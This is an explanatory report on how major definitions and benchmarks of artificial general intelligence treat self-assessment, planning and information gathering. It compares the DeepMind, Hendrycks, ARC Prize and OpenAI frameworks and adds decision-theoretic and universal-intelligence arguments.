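# Self-assessment, planning and independent information gathering as requirements for artificial general intelligence

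## What is meant by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as a chess program that can beat every living player but cannot book a train ticket. Researchers disagree about how broad and how able a system must be to count as general, and therefore about whether any existing system qualifies. But many expect such a system to assess its own limits accurately, to plan, and to find the information it needs on its own.

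### History of the term

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Gubrud used the phrase for the kind of AI that could run such production. These systems would equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be able to take over almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud added that they need not resemble a brain or be conscious, because only their ability to replace people in the work mattered.

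AI researchers got the name from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A few years after Gubrud's paper, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, gives the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel heard of it only some years later.

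The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the name "strong AI" instead, but Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted existing programs, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's idea of a computer that really has a mind. Other researchers preferred "human-level intelligence". The editors objected that people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine built very differently.

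In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The demand that a general system understand itself is therefore as old as the term's use in the field. Goertzel and Pennachin did not present their description as a test, and they conceded that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term".

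The term has not become better defined since. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Goertzel's circle treated the human level as an arbitrary point on a longer scale, whereas many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that surpasses everyone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google pointed out to Musser that this confuses two separate dimensions, how capable a system is and how general it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure it, and that others suspect companies of liking it for exactly that reason. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia gave no definition when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

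### Four families of definition

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues collected nearly twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus and that researchers would do better to pursue several specific goals. Still, most of the definitions relevant to this report fall into four groups, which differ in what an examiner would assess.

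Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. The best known is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already tied human-level AI to the automation of most paid tasks in 2005, but he wanted one educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs. The charter has no such condition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that it does not explicitly emphasise generality and that a large enough collection of specialised systems might arguably satisfy it. They also object to measuring AGI by money, and cite press reports from December 2024 of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would mean systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The principles OpenAI published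 in April 2026 place less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present questions of power, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

A cognitive definition compares a system with the range of human mental abilities, whether or not they have economic value. Burnell and colleagues divide these abilities into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and propose to test a system on each and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. On this view, a system that beats the median person on nine faculties but falls below the median on the tenth has a significant weakness, which its other scores do not offset. The approach makes "human level" fairly precise, but its list of faculties comes from human psychology. Burnell and colleagues accept that some of them may not matter for machines, and that machines may have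 abilities that people lack.

A third group of researchers defines AGI mainly by how a system acquires its skills. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems), defines AGI by "efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems" for which nobody designed or trained the system, as quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. This definition compares systems with humans by how efficiently they learn. If a person learns an unfamiliar card game in three rounds and a program needs a million to play as well, the two are equal under a cognitive definition, but the program is far behind under a learning-based one. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel also include the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas in general intelligence.

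Formal definitions measure an agent's intelligence without comparing it with people. The agent acts on an environment, receives observations and rewards in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The more successful it is across all computable environments, the more intelligent it is. An environment is computable if a computer program could generate its behaviour, which includes every board game and, many would say, the physical world. Marcus Hutter developed the theory from 2000 onwards and has a chapter on it in the 2007 book. In the same book, Goertzel and Pennachin credit this work with meaningfully formalising the field's ultimate goal, but not with providing a practical way to build anything. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise proposals for "universal intelligence" for presenting that choice as free of values.

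The same system can count as AGI under one family of definitions and not under another. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do an open-ended set of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article of September 2026, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that even much stronger models do not deserve the word "general", because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. The two sides could agree on all the facts, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judged the models by what they can do, while Bach judged them by how much data they needed to learn it.

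### What a system does and how it works inside

Definitions also differ, across the families, on whether capability alone is enough. Gubrud considered only what a system could do, as do Burnell and colleagues, who say that their taxonomy takes no position on the underlying mechanisms. Searle's "strong AI" is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. On that view, good answers alone are not enough, however many there are, because a machine might produce them without understanding anything.

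The difference between defining an ability by behaviour and defining it by mechanism matters for an ability like knowing one's own limits. Suppose a system states 80 percent confidence in a batch of answers and gets 80 percent of them right. It assesses itself well by the behavioural definition. It may be drawing on an internal signal of its own reliability, or it may have learned only which kinds of question are generally hard. Under the mechanistic definition, only the use of an internal signal counts as self-knowledge.

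Judging a system by its behaviour is practical because companies often do not disclose how their systems work. However, a system that has seen the answers in training will look as though it had worked them out, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private. They also depart from their own rule of judging by behaviour when their entry on reasoning adds that automatic pattern matching would typically not qualify, since that is a criterion about mechanism. Definitions based on learning do not fit neatly under either behaviour or mechanism, because an examiner has to know what the system met during training, and neither its answers nor its internal workings will reliably reveal that.

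### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Most of the systems now in dispute are built on a language model. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To predict words well, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world.

An agent is a model that acts in several steps and uses the result of each to choose the next, whereas a model that only answers a question produces text and stops. For example, an agent might run a program, read the error message and change the code. To do this it needs a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions.

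The harness can greatly change a model's benchmark score. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that ran the evaluation. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports both scores.

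Of the two numbers, Burnell and colleagues would measure Astra's intelligence by the one for the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the whole system and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this is odd, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Including tools can also spoil a test. If a test is meant to measure what a system remembers about history, but the system can search the web, the score mostly reflects its searching. At a minimum, they would give people in the comparison group the same tools as the machine.

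### The three abilities

Self-assessment is a system's judgement of what it knows, what it can do, and whether its current answer or action is right. Psychologists use the broader term metacognition for knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Planning means working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and revising it when events don't go as expected. Independent information gathering means noticing that information is missing and obtaining it unprompted, by asking, searching or experimenting. Experimenting by acting on an environment and observing what happens is usually called exploration.

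A household repair can require self-assessment, planning and independent information gathering. Suppose a neighbour's washing machine will not drain, and the person who offers to fix it has never opened that make before. The repairer judges that they are confident about hoses and pumps but know very little about control boards, so they decide in advance to stop if the fault turns out to be electronic. They plan to cut the power, close the tap, empty the drum and check the filter before taking off the back panel. The filter is clean, so the pump is now a more likely cause, and they change the plan. Along the way, they gather information by asking the neighbour when the trouble began, looking up in the manual how the panel comes off, and turning the pump's rotor by hand to feel whether something is jamming it.

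The abilities depend on one another in this example. A repairer who did not recognise the gaps in their knowledge would have no reason to open the manual. The plan determines which facts are worth finding, since the layout of the control board does not matter while a blocked pump remains the best explanation. The repairer then has to change the plan because of what they find out. A weakness in one ability can therefore look like a weakness in another. Somebody who breaks the panel's clips may have planned badly, or may have planned sensibly but wrongly believed that all such panels slide upwards.

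"Independent" can mean *without being told to* or *without help*. A repairer who decides to telephone the manufacturer acts without being told to, but gets help. An apprentice who works alone to follow the written instruction "find the part number" has no help, but shows no initiative. As a requirement for AGI, independent information gathering concerns initiative. A system therefore succeeds if it asks a well-chosen question, and fails if it keeps struggling without asking when the user could have settled the matter in a sentence. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" could mean either.

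Prompted and unprompted behaviour are harder to distinguish in AI agents, because the prompt may come from the harness. If the harness includes a standing instruction to check every fact against a source, the model's searches will look unprompted to the user, although the model is following that instruction. An evaluator who tests the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, will credit the system with the initiative. To find out what the model would do by itself, an evaluator has to remove the instruction and repeat the test.

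## Which definitions of AGI require these three abilities?

Almost no definition of AGI names all three abilities: self-assessment, planning and independent information gathering. Some name one or two, and others set a standard that a system could hardly meet without them. A requirement is explicit if the definition or its accompanying test names the ability, implied if a system would very probably need the ability to qualify, and absent if a system could qualify without it. A framework can also list an ability but give it so little weight that lacking it barely lowers a system's score.

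### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind first published its "Levels of AGI" in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and leave aside how it does it.
2. It should cover both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
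3. It should include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. It should ask what a system could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it, since legal or social objections may keep a capable system out of use.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life.
6. It should describe stages on a path instead of a single finishing line.

The stages are levels of performance. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each task's comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive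 tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues rated the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging, and they think "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier definitions meant by AGI.

Morris and colleagues address self-assessment in their third principle, where they call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites for systems to achieve generality". They give two examples, learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. A general system has to learn because its developers cannot prepare it for every use. It has to know when to ask so that it does what people want, and knowing when to ask depends on awareness of its own limits. Morris and colleagues connect this awareness with calibration, by which they mean a system's ability to predict how well it will do on a task and judge afterwards how well it did.

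That makes self-assessment an explicit requirement, along with part of information gathering. If an instruction mentions a customer called Smith and there are two, a system that asks which one is meant has noticed that it lacks information and obtained it. But Morris and colleagues do not list looking things up, experimenting or planning among the prerequisites. They praise proposals built on complex tasks with many steps, such as Mustafa Suleyman's idea of giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Planning is implied, because a system that could not plan would fail many such tasks.

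Morris and colleagues are less clear about how strictly the prerequisites apply. In discussing a future benchmark, they leave open whether any tasks should be compulsory, and they mention metacognitive tasks as a possible case. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. If the pass mark were 95% and questions about when to seek help made up 3% of the benchmark, a system that never asked for help could qualify. Morris and colleagues chose not to write the benchmark, and "prerequisite" will have no definite meaning until somebody does.

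Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy separately from AGI. Their autonomy scale runs from work without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. The owner of a very capable system may still prefer to use it as a tool. Morris and colleagues suspect that the higher levels of autonomy will work well only if the system knows when to ask for help, and their idea of a fully autonomous agent includes knowing when to consult people.

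### A score out of 100

A more exact proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. To specify what that covers, the paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points. The paper describes tasks for measuring each one instead of providing a fixed dataset, so that anyone can grade a system with the best material available at the time.

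| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

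OpenAI has since replaced both models with stronger ones, so the totals are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The weights are more informative. Planning is one item within on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 1 of the 100 points. The sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities, given the length of each stay, the available direct flights and the days a friend will be in one of them. Metacognition and information gathering have no items of their own, though two other items come close to them.

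One is avoiding hallucination, meaning false statements that a system presents as fact. It belongs to memory retrieval and carries 4 points. In the sample question, the system is asked for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. A system that recognises the limits of its knowledge is less likely to invent an answer. A system could also answer correctly because it knows Napoleon's career well, so the item measures a mixture of knowledge and self-assessment.

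The other is adaptation, worth 1 point. The example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work it out from being told only whether each choice was right. This is exploration on a very small scale. However, the examiner supplies all the cards and feedback, so the test-taker never has to notice that information is missing or decide where to look for it.

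GPT-5 received the point for planning but none for adaptation or avoiding hallucination. Full marks on those last two would have raised its total score from 57 to 62.

A system with zero on planning, adaptation and hallucination and full marks on everything else would score 100 − 1 − 1 − 4 = 94%. If it failed only on planning, it would score 99%. Neither system is AGI by this definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name for a score of 100%. If they had set the bar at 90%, both would qualify. The three items are therefore required only because every item is, including quickly spotting a target in a picture or a text, which is worth a single point. This standard is severe for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than having a college degree.

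"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score can mislead. It gives the example of a system that scores 90% but cannot store new long-term memories, and recommends publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. These would reveal a missing memory ability, which has its own score, but not a missing ability to plan, because planning is scored as part of reasoning and a system could lose one of its ten reasoning points for several reasons.

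Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of systems that use external search to make up for unreliable memory. They call this a "capability contortion", a workaround that can make a system look more general than it is. If a model looks up a date because it can't recall it reliably, they see a weakness in its memory, but the lookup counts in the model's favor under the standard of independent information gathering if the model noticed the gap itself. The disagreement probably arises because their framework is based on human tests, in which the examiner provides everything the test-taker may use.

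### A profile across ten faculties

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 gives self-assessment a much larger role. Burnell and colleagues distinguish eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

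They divide metacognition into three parts:

- **Knowledge** is what a system knows about itself in general: its abilities and limits, how it learns, what its memory contains and how it tends to behave.
- **Monitoring** is keeping track of how a mental process is going. It includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, judging one's progress in learning something, and remembering where a piece of information came from.
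- **Control** is using that knowledge and monitoring to change what one does, by correcting an error or choosing a better way to learn.

A student preparing for an exam knows that organic chemistry is a weak subject (knowledge), senses during a practice paper that the answer to question seven is probably wrong (monitoring), and then reworks it and spends the next evening on that chapter (control). Self-assessment, as this report defines it, covers the knowledge and the monitoring. Control makes them useful, because a student who senses the error but hands in the paper anyway gets the same mark as one who never noticed.

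Planning is one of the executive functions, the abilities that direct thought and action towards a goal. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to "formulate sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals". They compare it to building and pruning a decision tree. A planner considers possible next steps and what might follow from each, and discards the branches that do not help reach the goal. The definition does not mention revising a plan when events go differently, but they separately list cognitive flexibility and error correction, which cover much of that.

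Researchers classify these abilities in different ways, so a definition may still require an ability that it doesn't list under a separate heading. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as reasoning, while *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, counts it as a form of metacognitive control.

Independent information gathering has no faculty of its own in DeepMind's framework, and no other faculty fully covers it. Learning-strategy selection comes close, since it includes moving on from mastered material to unfamiliar material. Knowledge discovery, which Burnell and colleagues define as generating new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions, also comes close. It covers a chemist's experiment, but asking a colleague to clarify a date has no obvious place in the framework. Tool use, which would include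 running a web search, comes under generation, but that faculty covers how well a system carries out an action, not the decision to take it.

A deeper reason for the gap may be that Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and leave propensities out of the taxonomy. Gathering information without being told to is partly a propensity. A system may be able to ask a good question when instructed to, yet rarely ask one on its own.

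#### How the profile works

The profile gives the percentage of people in the comparison group whom the system outperforms on each of ten faculties. Suppose a system beats 99% of people on nine faculties and 5% on metacognition. Averaging the figures would give about 90% and hide the weakness in metacognition, which the profile shows. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence.

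Well under half of people would beat the median on all ten faculties, so a typical adult would fall short on at least one. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat all ten medians. The true share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Scoring each faculty separately stops strength in one from hiding weakness in another, but a weakness within a faculty may still be hidden. Burnell and colleagues list planning as one of six executive functions, along with goal setting, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. They leave open how to combine task results within a faculty, and the simplest method they mention is to pool them. With a plain average, a system that scored 95 out of 100 on five of the functions and 5 on planning would get 80 for the faculty. Evaluators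 therefore need the planning score itself to know whether a system can plan. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still have to demonstrate how each faculty relates to practical work.

### Tests built for the DeepMind framework

When Burnell and colleagues published the framework, they found that there were too few tests to fill in such a profile and that too many of the existing ones were public. DeepMind therefore ran a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where the gap in testing was widest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

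One of the prizes for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. Its co-author zxsimon describes the games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player has to find out by trial which creature beats which, and in some versions the pattern reverses partway through. So the battle games require information gathering as well as planning.

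The failures that zxsimon reports fit the division of metacognition into monitoring and control. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days of game time building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building. Qwen3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn, but then gathered too much information of the wrong kind, using about ten more turns to confirm that the alternatives were worse. By then the rules had reversed.

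These are individual games, and the human comparison group was five people, far from the representative sample the framework specifies. All five found the battle games trivial. zxsimon also doubts how much such scores show, because they depend on how well the prompt brings out a model's ability, and because nobody has established that success in these games carries over to real work.

A second test is closer to self-assessment. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, put 524 questions to each of 20 models available by April 2026. Most of the battery comes from experimental psychology, but Cacioli developed its 72-question task on seeking help within the DeepMind competition. Before each question, the model can choose to answer directly, for full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. A model that is 90% sure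 should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 points. One that is 40% sure should take the hint if it is likely to lead it to the right answer, and one that is 10% sure and would not benefit from a hint should decline.

Few models varied their choices much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for a hint on 13.9% of questions. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of them. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that knows nearly all the answers has little reason to ask for help. Gemini 3 Flash answered directly at least 97% of the time and earned 0.939 of the available credit, more than Haiku's 0.803. Measuring a model's judgement about when to ask, separately from its knowledge, would require questions that are about equally hard for every model.

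In the rest of the battery, Cacioli let the models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on this measure, while Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second on this measure. A single score would hide this difference. However, the most accurate models gave few wrong answers to withdraw, so their results on this measure depend on very few errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, got only one of the 88 questions on executive functions wrong. Cacioli also tested only models, so the battery lacks the human baseline that a profile needs.

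Google DeepMind's newest public benchmark tests reliability instead. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the set of 544 prompts on 24 November 2026. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it tests whether leading models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, instead of just once. This relates to a problem Burnell and colleagues had raised, that a system's results can vary wildly when it repeats a task. But a perfectly consistent system need not know its limits, plan or gather information, so a high score would not count directly towards any of the three abilities.

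### Learning new skills and doing paid work

ARC Prize, like Chollet, is concerned with how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It does not mention any of the three abilities in that aim, but it does in describing its latest test, ARC-AGI-3. Agents in the test's unfamiliar games must "perceive, explore, plan, and act" over many steps, and set their own goals when the objective is unclear (ARC Prize, 2026). Exploration is essential because agents can learn the rules only by trying things, whereas the human intelligence tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted involve barely any exploration.

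Efficiency connects the aim with the test. An agent that chooses informative moves needs fewer of them to work out a game, and one that plans wastes fewer once it knows the rules. The test at most implies self-assessment. An agent that explores well presumably somehow registers what it has not yet understood, but it never has to state its confidence, and it is not penalized for misjudging itself if its moves are good. ARC Prize does not treat the test as a definition, and the AGI Society notes ARC Prize's explicit warning that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

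OpenAI's charter, by contrast, names no mental abilities, so all three have to be inferred from its requirement for "highly autonomous" systems that do most paid work better than people. Autonomy alone would not imply them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treats the pursuit of goals as a separate dimension. A thermostat, for example, operates without guidance but does not plan or request information.

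The inference becomes much stronger once work is added to the definition. An accountant who closes a company's books for the year has to schedule tasks to meet a deadline, chase missing invoices, and flag doubtful entries. If a human supervisor did all this for an AI system, it might still produce excellent accounts, but it could hardly be called highly autonomous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that any task with several steps requires self-assessment, because an agent must know what it does not know, when to verify something, how much effort the task is likely to take, and when it has finished.

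Even so, the charter refers to "most" work, not all, so a system could meet the definition while doing badly in jobs that depend on planning or careful questioning, if it excelled in enough others. The required level of performance is high, however. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's threshold with their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and place most other definitions two levels lower. The charter sets this standard for a system's results, and evaluators would have to find out which abilities produced them.

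### The frameworks compared

The table applies the same three labels to each framework. For ARC Prize, it covers both the general aim and the ARC-AGI-3 test, because the explicit requirements come from the test.

| Framework | Self-assessment | Planning | Independent information gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Explicit: awareness of limits, calibration | Implied by the range of tasks | Explicit for asking people; searching and experimenting not named |
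| A Definition of AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Implied in part by avoiding hallucination (4 points of 100) | Explicit (1 point of 100) | Absent; adaptation (1 point of 100) comes nearest |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Explicit: within metacognition, one of ten faculties | Explicit: one of six executive functions | Implied in part by learning-strategy selection and knowledge discovery |
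| ARC Prize's aim and ARC-AGI-3 | Implied at most | Explicit in the test | Explicit in the test, as exploration |
| OpenAI's charter | Implied by "highly autonomous" work | Implied by "highly autonomous" work | Implied by "highly autonomous" work |

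## Why should a general intelligence need these three abilities?

Listing an ability in a definition does not show that a general system needs it. Burnell and colleagues only hypothesize that their ten faculties cover what a broadly capable system requires. The most familiar argument for needing these abilities comes from human psychology, but it is also the weakest. Stronger arguments come from decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) and from mathematical theories of ideal agents.

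### Acting on partial knowledge

A repairer can see that a washing machine's drum is full of water, but not which part has failed. AI researchers call this a partially observable decision problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines the world in such a problem by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action turns one state into another, the possible observations, and the probability that a state produces each observation. The decision problem adds rewards. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five positions, and its sensor sometimes returns "fail" instead of the position. The agent then does not know whether its last move worked.

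The standard approach is to keep a probability for every state the world might be in and revise these probabilities after each observation. An action can then be useful by changing the world, as replacing a pump does, or by changing only the probabilities, as measuring the voltage across the pump does.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) defines the value of information as the payoff a decision maker can expect with the information minus the payoff they can expect without it. Claude Shannon's earlier theory of information measured how improbable a message was and ignored its consequences. Howard pointed out that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper were equally probable, news of either would carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

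The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the action it expects to be best. The agent can always act as it would have without the information, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do better if some possible finding would change its choice.

### Two repairs and one check

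Suppose a repair system has narrowed a fault down to the pump or the control board, and can replace only one of them. The right repair is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. Given the evidence, the probability that the pump is at fault is 0.7. Replacing the pump immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A perfect check lowers the value by 1 but always leads to the right repair, so checking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

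Now suppose that the system has the same evidence but puts the probability at 0.99. It then values acting at once at 9.8, so even a perfect check could add only 0.2. That is less than the 1 that checking would subtract from the payoff, so the system skips the check. Its real expected payoff is still 4, which is 5 less than if it had checked. The system calculated correctly from 0.99 but misjudged its own knowledge, and an observer would see only a failure to gather information.

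More generally, if the likelier repair has probability p of being right, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and checking first is worth 9:

| Probability that the likelier repair is right | Act at once | Check first | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9 | −0.8 |

The check is worthwhile only below a probability of 0.95. A system that should assign 0.7 but assigns 0.9 therefore loses nothing, because it still checks. Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in this example, since a system that should assign 0.99 but assigns 0.7 runs an unnecessary check and loses only 0.8.

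A system with no self-assessment could follow a fixed rule. If it always checks, it earns 9 in the original case, as much as a system that judges its own knowledge perfectly. The rule does less well when the cases vary. Suppose half the jobs have a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.99. Never checking then earns an average of 6.9, always checking earns 9, and checking only the doubtful jobs earns 9.4. If the price of a check rises to 5, the averages become 6.9, 5 and 7.4, so the better fixed rule is now never to check. A specialised system may meet so little variety that its designers can choose a good rule in advance. That is much harder for a general system, so the argument for self-assessment gets stronger as the range of tasks widens.

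Most real checks are imperfect. A test that identifies the faulty part 80% of the time raises the expected payoff from 4 to 6, so it is still worth running if doing so subtracts 1. A test that is right 70% of the time doesn't raise the expected payoff at all. Even when it points to the control board, the chance that the board is faulty is only 50%, so the system has no reason to change its choice.

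The system uses self-assessment to decide whether to check, but it also needs planning because the check itself earns −1. A system that compared only immediate payoffs would always choose replacing the pump, which earns +4, over checking. To prefer the check, it has to consider the repair that follows. Planning also puts the check before the replacement, since a later check would still earn −1 but could no longer affect the choice.

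This argument applies only to tasks where something important is hidden and the system can discover it with reasonable effort. A chess player needs to plan but has no hidden pieces to look for. Acting at random can also sometimes replace knowledge. Cifuentes describes a world in which two states look identical but call for different actions. A memoryless agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way gets stuck there, while one that moves at random eventually reaches its goal. Moving at random is good enough there because neither delay nor error is penalized. In the repair example, by contrast, choosing a part at random is worth 0.

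### Universal intelligence

Decision theory begins with a particular problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover every computable problem at once in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). From ten definitions by psychologists they distilled one of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

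- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
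- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for it. The dispute matters because different weights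 would change how much a given weakness lowers an agent's score. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, although Legg and Veness tried to turn the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The formula contains no term for planning, self-assessment or information gathering. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whichever such capacities an agent has. They can still show that an agent with no foresight scores lower. In one of their environments, the agent stands at the foot of a playground slide. Resting there brings a small reward each turn. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding down on the next turn brings sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom and collects less than a fifth of what it would get by climbing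 whenever it could. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two rewards climbs. Like the repair system's check, climbing accepts a small loss now for a larger gain on the next step.

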